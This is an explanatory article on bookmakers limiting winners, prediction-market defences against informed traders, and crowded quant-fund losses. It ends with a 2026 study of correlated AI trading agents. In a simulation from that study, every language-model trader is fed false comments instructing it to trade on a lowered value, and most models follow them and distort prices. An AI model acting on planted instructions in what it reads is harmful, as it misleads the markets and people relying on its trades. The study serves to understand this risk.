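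Massachusetts bookmakers have 48 hours to send a bettor a notice explaining why they limited the account, and must send another each time they cut the limit further. The rule also covers limits imposed years earlier. Bookmakers must keep copies of the notices for the commission to audit (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*). One operator suggested that "due to a business decision" was a sufficient reason, which a commissioner called "kind of offensive". The rule does not restrict how far a bookmaker can cut a limit.

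Sportsbooks' first explanations for limiting bettors were mostly vague. DraftKings told one bettor that it had seen signs of "targeting perceived market inefficiency", which could describe anyone looking for good odds. Two of its letters contained the same typo, so Edelstein concluded that they came from a template. FanDuel cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing", and BetMGM cited playing "low-volume or unusual markets", according to AlienWP's *Massachusetts sportsbook limit rule what bettors need to know* (2026).

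These phrases describe the bets a customer chose and when they placed them, which fits Andrews' account of being limited while losing. None of them would help a customer work out whether resembling other accounts had contributed to a limit, and Fanatics didn't say which "network" it meant.

Some bettors also reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. The commission replied that the rule covers limits but not closures, and that it would follow up if closures became a common substitute, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. More than half of the restricted accounts in the British figures had been closed, so this gap in the rule could become large.

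### The arguments over limits

Bookmakers defend limits as self-protection. Matt Kalish, a co-founder of DraftKings, argued in June 2026 that every gambling game gives the house a built-in advantage, and that companies everywhere turn away people who systematically remove it, as casinos do with card counters. Haralabos Voulgaris, a professional bettor, replied that a bookmaker sets its own odds, so a customer who beats them has only exposed bad odds. Card Player (2026) reported the exchange.

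Bookmakers worry about a tiny share of accounts because those accounts can take most of their margin. Suppose ordinary customers lose 4.5% of what they stake and skilled customers win 5%. If skilled customers hold 0.64% of accounts but each bets 100 times as much as an ordinary customer, they place 39% of the money staked. The bookmaker then keeps less than 1% of all stakes, before paying staff and taxes. If skilled customers place 47% of the money, the bookmaker keeps nothing. A good AI forecast that spread among ordinary customers would have the same effect without anyone placing a large bet.

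The law in many places also allows operators to restrict winning customers. Britain imposes no duty to accept bets, and the law firm Wiggin points out that successful gamblers are not a protected group under discrimination law. But the regulator expects operators to be open with customers about when and why they may face restrictions. Wiggin expects strong resistance if operators have to disclose their reasons in individual cases.

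Critics object most to the contrast between how bookmakers treat winners and losers. Alec McCarren, a Massachusetts bettor who builds sports models, told the state's commission that companies limit customers who follow the rules while offering VIP perks and heavy advertising to those who keep losing. The state's data support part of that complaint, since customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs and very few limited customers were. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026), an investigation published on 26 October, also contrasts the perks for people losing large sums with the treatment of the biggest winners.

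Operators told the Massachusetts commission that they had limited the vast majority of these customers for breaking rules, not for winning. Several bettors who received notices denied the allegations. The link between limits and closing line value can't settle the dispute, because someone who exploits a slow odds update beats the closing line just as a good forecaster does.

*Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports a prediction by Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the commission, that bookmakers would respond to a ban on limits by offering other customers worse odds, fewer markets and fewer promotions. France and Spain do not let bookmakers limit individual customers' stakes, and Australia has minimum bet rules that let customers place a bet large enough to win a specified amount. Comparing the odds and range of bets in those countries with Britain's would help test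 Gouker's prediction.

Gouker's preferred solution was to license more companies that welcome skilled bettors, including exchanges. Such bookmakers combine high limits with low margins and fast-changing odds, and Prime Sports' loss in 2024 shows how little room for error that leaves. A company that keeps 1.5% of the money bet needs about three times as much betting as one that keeps 4.7% to earn the same revenue.

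Low margins help someone with an AI forecast, but a low-margin bookmaker corrects a mistaken price after accepting the first few bets. A retail bookmaker may leave the price up for longer and limit the people who take it. When thousands of people have the same forecast, most of them would arrive too late at the low-margin bookmaker and might eventually be limited at the retail one.

### Where limited customers go

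Some bettors admit that limits have led them to bet through other people or return to unregulated bookmakers, according to SkayNews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors*, which draws on interviews with 20 bookmakers and successful bettors. Offshore operators in Costa Rica told the journalist David Hill that legal betting in the United States had at first taken a lot of their business, but that tighter limits were now sending some winning customers back, according to CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*.

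Andrew Rhodes, the head of Britain's Gambling Commission, has also raised the concern that when one person bets through several accounts, the checks designed to stop crime, protect vulnerable gamblers and spot match-fixing work less well. Bookmakers can also face consequences for bets placed on another person's account. In November 2026 the Massachusetts commission ordered a formal hearing for FanDuel over proxy bets on Bill Simmons's account (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts Sends FanDuel to Hearing Over Simmons Proxy Bets*). The case doesn't appear to involve an attempt to avoid limits.

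Proxy betting also gives bookmakers more reason to suspect unconnected people who happen to bet alike, such as users of the same chatbot. Each group of similar accounts that turns out to belong to one professional makes the next group look more suspicious.

Other limited customers move to exchanges and prediction markets. A columnist at InGame, whom several bookmakers limited for arbitrage, no longer feels a need for bookmakers because Kalshi offers the same kinds of bet without the limits. Exchanges don't pay winners out of their own money, so they have less reason to turn winners away, though some charge their most successful customers extra fees.

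## How exchanges and prediction markets defend against fast, informed traders

Exchanges don't lose money when a customer wins, but the market makers who keep offers on the order book do. If market makers lose too much, they leave, and everybody else has nobody to trade with. Exchanges therefore protect them with delays, fees and payments, most of which reduce the edge of a bettor with a good forecast.

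### The market maker's problem

In Kyle's model, the market maker sees everyone's orders before setting a price, but on an order book it has to post its prices first. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1985 how it should set those prices.

Take a contract that has a 50% chance of paying $1. A share m of traders already know the result, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the contract is going to pay, every informed trader buys and so do half of the others, so the next customer is a buyer with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it isn't going to pay, only uninformed customers buy, with probability (1 − m)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that the contract pays, given that somebody has just bought it, is also the price at which the market maker breaks even:

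break-even selling price = (1 + m) / 2

At m = 20%, the market maker sells at 60 cents and buys at 40. Out of 100 customers, about 10 are informed buyers who each cost it 40 cents, and about 40 are uninformed buyers who each overpay by 10 cents on average. The uninformed buyers' overpayments therefore cover the market maker's losses to the informed buyers.

Each purchase is evidence that the contract will pay, so the market maker raises its selling price from 60 cents to about 69 cents after one purchase and 77 cents after two. Ten informed traders who buy one contract each, one after another, make $1.43 in total. If all ten buy before the market maker can change its price, they each pay 60 cents and make $4 in total.

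A market maker that expects informed traders to arrive in groups has to charge more from the start. If 20 of every 100 arrivals are groups of ten informed traders, the market maker receives 200 informed orders and 80 ordinary ones. Informed orders then make up 71% of the total, and the formula gives a selling price of 86 cents.

Bettors rarely know the result, so real gaps are much smaller. If informed traders know only whether the true chance is 55% or 45%, the break-even price is 51 cents when they arrive one at a time and 53.6 cents when they arrive in groups of ten. At 53.6 cents, most of their 5-cent advantage is gone, and Kalshi's fee would take the rest.

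AI agents that trade on the same forecast can be a risk to a market maker even when the forecast is wrong. General-purpose models have mostly lost money when trading at real prices, so a market maker should usually profit from them. But if ten agents with the same mistaken forecast each buy one contract at 60 cents, the market maker either gains $6 or loses $4, and it can't tell them from ten informed agents until the contract settles.

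### Races for stale prices

A price is stale when news has changed the true chance of an event but the market maker hasn't yet changed its offer. Suppose 500 contracts are on offer at 50 cents when news makes them worth 60. Whoever buys them first makes $50 at the market maker's expense, unless the market maker cancels the offer first.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim analysed this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). When everyone is equally fast, the market maker loses the race half the time against one rival, 90% of the time against nine and 99% of the time against 99. Each of the 99 rivals can expect to win about 50 cents on average, so each is willing to spend up to that on being faster, and together they can spend nearly all of the $50 at stake.

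They compared futures on the S&P 500 index in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Traders had spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a cable between the two cities. The typical price gap between the futures and the fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap hardly changed.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that include failed orders. Each large British share had about one race a minute, and a typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The sums at stake in each race were small, but they estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

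AI agents that react to the same news would create the same kind of race, though a slower one. Simple programs will react faster than a language model to anything they can read, such as a goal or a change in the Bitcoin price. Language models could compete with each other over news that needs interpreting, with the advantage going to whoever has a faster model or a better connection. Polymarket already lets verified traders apply for a faster connection by putting their servers beside its main ones in London, according to a Chinese copy of its documentation, Jishuzhan's *Polymarket开发文档*.

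Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a fraction of a second and fill them all at one price. The 99 rivals would have to outbid each other, and the 500 contracts would sell for close to 60 cents. Batching would work especially well against traders who share a forecast, since they would all bid towards the same price. Polymarket and Kalshi both match orders continuously.

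### Wider gaps and smaller offers

Market makers can protect themselves without the exchange's help by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Ordinary traders pay for the wider gap on every trade. The price also becomes less informative, because anyone whose forecast falls inside the gap has no reason to trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found much wider gaps on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers every trade on Polymarket's first exchange between November 2022 and April 2026, found that the quality of trading conditions strongly predicted how well the market forecast.

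The other option is to offer less at each price. Kalshi's *API Documentation* describes a tool for this called order groups. A market maker sets the number of contracts it is willing to trade within 15 seconds, and once it reaches that number, Kalshi cancels its remaining orders in the group. If a thousand identical agents correctly buy at 60 cents, a market maker with a limit of 300 loses about $120 at most. The next ordinary customer may then find no contracts on offer.

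An automated market maker, the formula Polymarket used before it adopted an order book, also limits losses. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the most the market maker can lose is b × ln n, where n is the number of possible outcomes and b is a setting that controls how slowly the price moves. With b at $1,000 and two outcomes, the limit is $693, however many people buy. But someone has to cover that loss, and when b is small, large orders move the price quickly.

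### Delaying the fastest orders

A speed bump holds an order briefly before it can trade. Prediction markets usually delay only takers, which gives market makers a chance to cancel stale offers. According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, an order that would trade immediately is held first, cannot be cancelled during the delay, and then trades only if the offer is still there.

Polymarket has repeatedly changed how long it delays takers' orders. According to MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes news, the delay in crypto markets was once 500 milliseconds, and traders noticed in early 2026 that it had disappeared without an announcement. Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) lists a cut from 250 to 50 milliseconds on 17 August and an increase to 150 on 4 September. That Polymarket reversed part of the cut within three weeks suggests that market makers were losing too much, but it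 gave no reason in the changelog.

Sports markets have longer delays because a spectator in the stadium can bet before the score reaches anyone else. Polymarket's documentation has listed a one-second delay for them. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reported that Crypto.com, which runs a regulated American prediction market, holds customers' sports orders for three seconds but exempts market makers. In December 2025, Kalshi asked its regulator for permission to delay some orders. It did not specify whose orders, and said at the time that it had not decided whether to delay any.

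The delay applies to everyone who takes a price, including bettors who are not at the stadium. Alfonso Straffon, a former sports trader, says in MEXC's *Market makers exempt as Crypto.com slows retail wagers in live sports betting* (2025) that it also protects market makers from people who "correctly anticipate a sudden, market-wide move in the odds". The delay therefore reduces the value of forecasting well, as well as the value of seeing events first from the stadium.

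Evidence from share trading on order delays is mixed. In 2015 TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds while letting market makers avoid the wait. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that market makers on Alpha lost less to informed traders, but that trading conditions worsened across Canadian exchanges overall. Delays can also deter customers that an exchange wants to keep. The crypto exchange Kraken delays takers' orders in many of its markets but exempts the ten busiest to avoid slowing active traders there, according to its *Maker Protection*.

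A speed bump does little against a crowd with a shared forecast. It helps a market maker that gets the same news from another source during the delay. If the market maker's only warning is the first purchase, it gets no extra time, because orders that arrive a few milliseconds apart also finish waiting a few milliseconds apart.

Polymarket has also reduced one incentive for traders to race. Its short crypto contracts, which pay out according to whether a coin's price rises or falls, used to settle on a single price at the end. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found signs of manipulation in these contracts, mostly those on Bitcoin. Since August 2026 the contracts have settled on an average price, which now covers 60 seconds for the five-minute contracts. A trader who moves the coin's price for just the last second affects about a sixtieth of that 60-second average.

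### Charging the people who take prices

Polymarket charged no trading fees until 7 January 2026, when it began charging takers on 15-minute crypto contracts. Bots had been buying these contracts at close to 50 cents when Polymarket's prices lagged behind the large crypto exchanges, then selling once the price caught up. One account made thousands of these trades in a month with very few losses, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*.

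The fee spread to most other markets during the year. Under rules that took effect on 20 November 2026, Polymarket charges takers:

fee = number of contracts × rate × price × (1 − price)

The fee rate is 0.05 for sports, elections, finance, technology and short Bitcoin contracts, and 0.01 for weather, economics, culture and most other politics. Geopolitics contracts have no fee. Kalshi uses the same formula with a rate of 0.07 for takers, and charges makers about a quarter as much, according to River Markets' *Kalshi fees*. InGame (2026) lists a flat fee of 2 cents a contract at the broker Robinhood.

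The fee matters most when the edge is small. The table shows how much of a 4% edge remains after fees for a bettor who buys at 50 cents when the true chance is 52%.

| Where the bettor buys | Fee per contract | Edge after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, geopolitics | 0¢ | 4.0% |
| Polymarket, weather or economics | 0.25¢ | 3.5% |
| Polymarket, sports or elections | 1.25¢ | 1.5% |
| Kalshi | 1.75¢ | 0.5% |
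| Robinhood | 2¢ | 0% |

Polymarket also runs a separate regulated exchange for Americans, Polymarket US. Its *Trading Fee Schedule* lists a taker fee of only 0.1% of the amount paid and an equal payment to the maker.

Unlike a speed bump, a fee works against many bettors with the same forecast, because each of them pays it. But it stops only bets whose edge is smaller than the fee, and slow, careful bettors pay it too. There is no good measurement of whether Polymarket's fees reduced the bots' profits. Trading in its short crypto contracts rose from a few million dollars a day in October 2025 to between $30 million and $40 million by March 2026, so the fees didn't drive traders away. The launch of five-minute contracts in February explains part of that growth.

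The heaviest traders also get much of the fee back. Polymarket returns 10% to 60% of it depending on how much a customer trades, with an adjustment for price. With the full 60% back, the fee on a sports contract bought at 50 cents is half a cent. A bettor who correctly estimates the chance at 51% would then make half a cent per contract on average, while a customer with the same forecast and no rebate would lose a quarter of a cent. Rebates give computer teams the same advantage in racing pools.

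Bettors can avoid Polymarket's fee by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. But they then face the same problem as a market maker, because their offers are most likely to trade when somebody else knows more or when everyone using the same AI model has just changed their mind.

### Charging winners and separating customers

The betting exchange Betfair charges its most successful customers extra. It introduced a premium charge in 2008 and raised the top rate to 60% of profits in 2011. In 2025 it replaced the charge with an "expert fee" of up to 40% on profits above a yearly threshold.

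A fee of 1.25 cents on each bet deters any bet with a smaller expected profit, but a charge on overall profit does not. After a 40% charge, a bet with an expected profit of one cent is still worth 0.6 cents, so the bettor has no reason to stop making it. The charge raises money but does little to protect other customers from informed orders, and it can push winners towards cheaper exchanges.

Stockbrokers use a third method, separating small investors from informed traders. Many American brokers send customers' orders to trading firms such as Citadel Securities instead of to an exchange. These firms pay for the orders and usually offer slightly better prices than the exchange, because small investors are less likely than traders on the exchange to know something the firms don't.

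When uninformed orders go elsewhere, the traders who remain on the exchange get worse prices. Suppose an exchange has 20 informed traders and 80 others, and half of the others' orders leave. The informed share rises from 20% to 33%, and the break-even selling price rises from 60 cents to 67. An AI forecast shared widely among small investors would threaten this arrangement, since their orders would no longer be uninformed.

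Kalshi separates some trading in a similar way. Customers who want a combination of several outcomes can ask market makers for a price. After the customer accepts, the market maker still has to confirm, so it can check for news and back out. Kalshi limits how often market makers back out by temporarily blocking those that confirm too few of the trades customers accept. Customers can also hide the identifier that would let market makers recognise them, which matters to a bettor who wins often.

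### Paying market makers to stay

Both platforms pay market makers directly. Under Polymarket's Maker Rebates Program, makers who have traded at least $200,000 in 30 days, by its weighted measure, receive 3% to 15% of the taker fees their offers generate. At the top rate, a sports contract that sells for 50 cents earns the maker 0.19 cents. That would cover the maker's losses to informed traders only if they made up no more than a few trades in a hundred.

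Polymarket offers larger rewards for quoting prices when the risk is greater. For the March 2026 college basketball tournament, it offered more than $2 million to traders who kept good prices on the book. The rewards on each game's main contract were $7,500 per day before the game and $60,000 per day during it, and only offers that stayed up for at least 3.5 seconds counted. The eightfold difference is a rough guide to how much riskier it is to quote a price during a game, when someone in the stadium may already have seen the next score.

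Kalshi's first formal market-making scheme began in March 2024 and required members to quote prices in certain contracts during set hours, according to its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*. Kalshi has since added an auction, described in its *Liquidity Provider Program*, in which approved firms name the smallest payment they would accept to keep quotes posted in a particular series of markets. A separate scheme, the *Liquidity Incentive Program*, pays most ordinary American members for leaving offers on the order book and runs until 1 January 2027.

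Kalshi also owns a market-making company. Retail traders have filed a proposed class action accusing Kalshi of making money by betting against its customers. A co-founder replied that the company is managed separately and gets no special treatment, and Kalshi has called the company's share of sports trading "minute", according to InGame. If the company did profit from customers' losses, Kalshi would have one of bookmakers' motives for limiting winners.

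### Bots and arbitrage

Polymarket and Kalshi both welcome automated trading and publish tools that any program, including an AI agent, can use to trade. Since June 2026, a Polymarket user has been able to place up to 200 orders a second over a ten-minute period. An earlier limit was five a second. New York's racetracks, by comparison, treat anything above six bets a second as computer betting.

There seems to be no credible estimate of the share of trading on either platform that comes from bots. Polymarket's public records show which account made a trade but not whether a person or a program controls it. It is hard even to tell whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. The direction inferred from Polymarket's live data feed matched the permanent records only about 59% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

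The best evidence of what automated traders earn concerns arbitrage, which needs no forecast. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. In the simplest case, a contract on an event costs 45 cents and the contract against it costs 50. One of them must pay a dollar, so buying both for 95 cents guarantees a profit of 5 cents, as long as both orders go through.

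They found at least one apparent opportunity of this kind in 7,051 of 17,218 questions, or 41%. That figure is probably too high because they counted a contract's price as zero when it had not traded for two and a half hours, which could make a quiet market look like a bargain. The $40 million estimate is more reliable because it covers profits that traders actually took.

Some arbitrage involves two markets with linked outcomes, such as who wins a state and by how much. Saguillo and colleagues used a DeepSeek language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 American election. After an automatic check, 374 pairs looked usable, but the researchers read them and kept only 13. In most of the rejected pairs, either the outcomes were too loosely linked to guarantee a profit, such as the winner of one swing state and the winner of the election, or the model had confused different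 results, such as the popular vote and the electoral college.

Profits from the simple kind of arbitrage are probably smaller now. Traders in that period paid no fee, while at today's rate for sports or elections the two purchases in the example would cost 2.5 cents in fees, half of the profit. Traders would also have to be quick. *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (Yang, 2026) found that price errors within a single basketball market typically lasted 3.6 seconds. Every bot that adds the two prices gets the same answer, so only speed determines which ones profit.

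### Whether restricted bettors move to prediction markets

Some bettors limited by bookmakers have switched to exchanges and prediction markets. Dorson reported that Gouker, the Massachusetts commission's consultant, recommended such platforms to the commission because they don't limit winners.

Nobody has measured how many restricted bettors have switched to prediction markets. Analysts quoted in *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* estimate that prediction markets take about 5% of the money that would otherwise go to legal American sportsbooks, or roughly $8 billion a year. That money could come from a few thousand restricted professionals or from millions of casual customers. River Markets puts Kalshi's trading at $39.7 billion over the twelve months to February 2026, about 87% of it on sports. This gives restricted bettors plenty to bet on, but sports also appeal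 to casual customers. A survey asking Kalshi's sports traders whether a bookmaker had ever limited them would answer the question.

If restricted bettors do move to the exchanges in large numbers, the informed share of traders there would rise, because bookmakers would keep the customers who know little. Market makers would widen their spreads in response. Some winning bettors could then bet as much as they liked, but only at prices that left them no edge.

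## How shared positions turn separate losses into one large loss

People who bet on the same forecast win and lose together. If their forecasts were unrelated, one bettor's bad week would usually be a good week for someone else. Anyone betting their own money can lose only their stake, even when many others make the same mistake. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the buyer and seller of a contract each put up everything they could lose before the trade goes through.

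When traders have borrowed money and their holdings lose value, their lenders want part of the loan back, and the traders have to sell something to repay it. Their sales lower the price, so everyone else with the same holdings loses money too, and some may have to sell as well. In his 2009 speech, Stein warned about both borrowing and crowding, each of which makes the other more dangerous.

### How forced selling spreads

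Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money, borrows $70 and holds $80 of shares. Its leverage, the value of its holdings divided by its own money, is eight. If the shares fall by 3%, they are worth $77.60. The fund still owes $70, so only $7.60 of its own money is left and its leverage has risen to about ten. To get back to eight, it can hold only $60.80 of shares, so it has to sell $16.80. The general rule is:

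forced sale = (leverage − 1) × loss

Here that is 7 × $2.40.

Now suppose that every $100 of sales lowers the price by 1%. One fund's sales lower it by only 0.17%. Ten identical funds together sell $168 of shares and lower the price by 1.7%. Each fund then loses another $1.02 on the shares it kept and has to sell another $7.15. This second round of sales lowers the price by another 0.7%, which sets off a third. The rounds get smaller because the funds have fewer shares left each time.

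| Identical funds | Price fall from the first forced sales | Total price fall | What each fund has left of its $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 3.2% | $7.49 |
| 5 | 0.84% | 4.0% | $6.96 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 5.7% | $6.00 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11.8% | $3.27 |

Every row starts with the same 3% fall. In a group of twenty, each fund loses two-thirds of its money, although it made the same bet with the same borrowing as the lone fund that lost a quarter. If the funds held unrelated shares, each would lower only the price of its own shares, and their losses would be close to the one in the first row.

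The price may recover later, but the funds do not get all their money back. If the price returned to where it started, a fund that never sold would have its $10 again, while each of the ten funds would have about $8.90 because it would own only about $48 of shares during the recovery.

### The losses of August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007 to American quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares with statistical models. Goldman Sachs' Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% that week, according to press reports at the time, and one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Yet the overall stock market rose on the first two days of heavy losses.

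Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) uses a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better, in equal dollar amounts. It makes money when prices overshoot and come back. Khandani and Lo ran it on about 3,600 American companies, first without extra borrowing and then with leverage of eight, meaning that a fund with $10 of its own money buys $40 of shares and sells $40 of others short.

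| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Strategy | Strategy with leverage of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns, and the leveraged version lost just over a quarter of its capital. Over the whole week, however, the strategy lost only 0.43% and the leveraged version lost 1.72% (5.52% if daily gains and losses compounded), so a fund that could keep its positions had a fairly ordinary week.

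Many funds could not keep their positions, or chose not to. A fund that has lost a quarter of its capital has to close about a quarter of its positions to keep its leverage the same. Funds that cut back on Wednesday and Thursday missed part of Friday's rebound.

Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more funds had sold a large portfolio very quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on subprime mortgages. The sales lowered the prices of shares similar funds owned, and buying to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which caused more losses on Thursday. The rebound supports this account, because prices would probably have stayed down if the funds' models had been wrong about the companies.

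### The evidence that the funds were crowded

One clue is that the strategy's losses were worst on companies between the smallest and the largest, where quantitative funds probably had most of their money. From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy lost 9.33% on shares in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies but gained about 2.5% on the smallest tenth. Funds probably held less at either end because the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in large amounts and the largest companies' shares offer this strategy little profit.

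Competition also seems to have been shrinking the edge for years. The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Over the same period, investors put a lot of money into funds of this general type, and those in one database managed more than $160 billion by the start of 2007. Calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked also explain some of the decline.

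A smaller edge leads to more borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of nearly eight in 2006 to match the average return it earned in 1998 with leverage of two. Competition had therefore left the funds with thinner profits and larger debts. Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in the same strategy in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble.

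The funds could reach similar positions without copying each other, because they tested their ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns in it. Many also used risk software from the same few suppliers. The shared data is the closest parallel to AI, since developers also train separate models on much of the same text. But none of the funds' models in 2007 resembled a modern language model.

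Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative because all their evidence was indirect. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to date the selling more precisely. Their simulations suggested a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m., so the selling began before the worst losses. They also found that market makers temporarily pulled back starting on 8 August. With fewer market makers willing to buy, each forced sale moves the price further.

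### Smaller losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have lost money together several times since the summer of 2025, though on a much smaller scale. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative funds that trade shares lost 4.2% between June and late July 2025, while American shares rose by about 8%. Managers who choose shares by their own judgement avoided similar losses.

MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) points to shares that many investors had bet against, which rose strongly while profitable companies and recent winners did badly. Shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than either feature alone would predict, so funds that had shorted them lost from both features. Shares with extreme scores on measures such as momentum and profitability also began to move together less, which MSCI takes as a sign that funds were closing crowded positions.

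MSCI had no record of the funds' holdings, and it sells crowding data to investors. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that funds won back about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month. That recovery fits MSCI's account, because price moves caused by forced or hurried selling often reverse.

Quantitative funds were down 1.7% partway through October 2025 after popular trades in technology, gold and cryptocurrencies reversed, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*. One Renaissance Technologies fund reportedly lost about 15% in the first ten days of the month. In early January 2026, crowded trades in American shares also reversed. Goldman estimated that quantitative funds lost about 1%, and UBS estimated that those focused on the United States lost 2.8%, according to Hedgeweek's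 *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026).

The best-documented episode of 2026 came in the summer. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* describes a Goldman note showing that quant funds' gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later. The losses came from bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market. Stock-picking managers, who had crowded into technology shares, lost 2.2% over the same period and sold so heavily that hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year.

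These losses were a few per cent, compared with a quarter or more of a leveraged fund's capital in 2007. They may have been smaller partly because funds sold before their lenders forced them to. The figures are banks' estimates from their own clients' accounts, and nothing in them suggests that language models were to blame. They do show that funds with separately built models still hold many of the same positions.

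### The part of the risk that stays

Andrew Lo returned to shared positions nearly two decades later, with Jillian Ross, Eric So and two other colleagues, this time with AI traders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) divides each agent's order into two parts. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, one part of the order responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards the true value. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to a news story. If N agents have a correlation of ρ between these unexplained parts, and each part has a variance of σ², the formula behind the effective number of forecasters can be written as:

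variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, does not.

The researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario and removed the part that the gap explained. The remaining variance was about 0.021 for a single model, and averaging an unlimited number of such models would only reduce it to 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, close to the 0.46 that Chen found between the errors of newer models on general tests.

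Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, those with higher average capability had more similar unexplained behaviour, whether capability was measured by exam scores or by users' ratings of the models' answers. Having the same developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not remove the main source of the similarity.

Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the finding is less certain than its statistical tests suggest. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would make them look less alike even if they shared the same habits. The floor depends on the size of the models' unexplained trades as well as their correlation, so a better model can be more like its rivals and still add less risk if its unexplained trades are small enough. The study estimates one floor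 for the whole group, so it doesn't show that the floor rises with capability.

### When the shared information is sound and when it is false

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share with AI traders. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders placed random orders. The rest were copies of one language model, each given recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. A market maker quoted prices, and the share price moved with the balance of buying and selling.

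Ross and colleagues found that replacing random traders with AI traders made the price follow the true value more closely for all three models they tried. When every trader was an AI agent, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most capable model left the largest gap because it placed the smallest orders for a given mistake in the price. The overall improvement came from the competition Kyle described, and here agreement between the agents was useful. The task was also easy because the agents were given the estimate of the true value. Ross and colleagues also report that the AI traders made the market less stable at its worst moments.

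The next test also gave every AI trader eight comments on the market in every round. In one version the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, and the AI traders still followed the true value better than random traders did. In the other, all eight said the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure.

When the true value jumped to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value between about $92 and $96, so it would sell when it should buy. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Gemini's 68%. With the vague comments, all three models' orders had pushed it in the right direction every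 time.

Every added agent made the false-information market worse, because all of them read the same comments. Mixing models from different companies would probably have helped less than giving the agents different sources. Ross and colleagues separate habits shared within a model family from influences that reach everyone, and mixing families reduces only the shared habits. One influence on all the agents in their simulation was that they started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and reacted alike, as the ten funds did in the forced-selling example.

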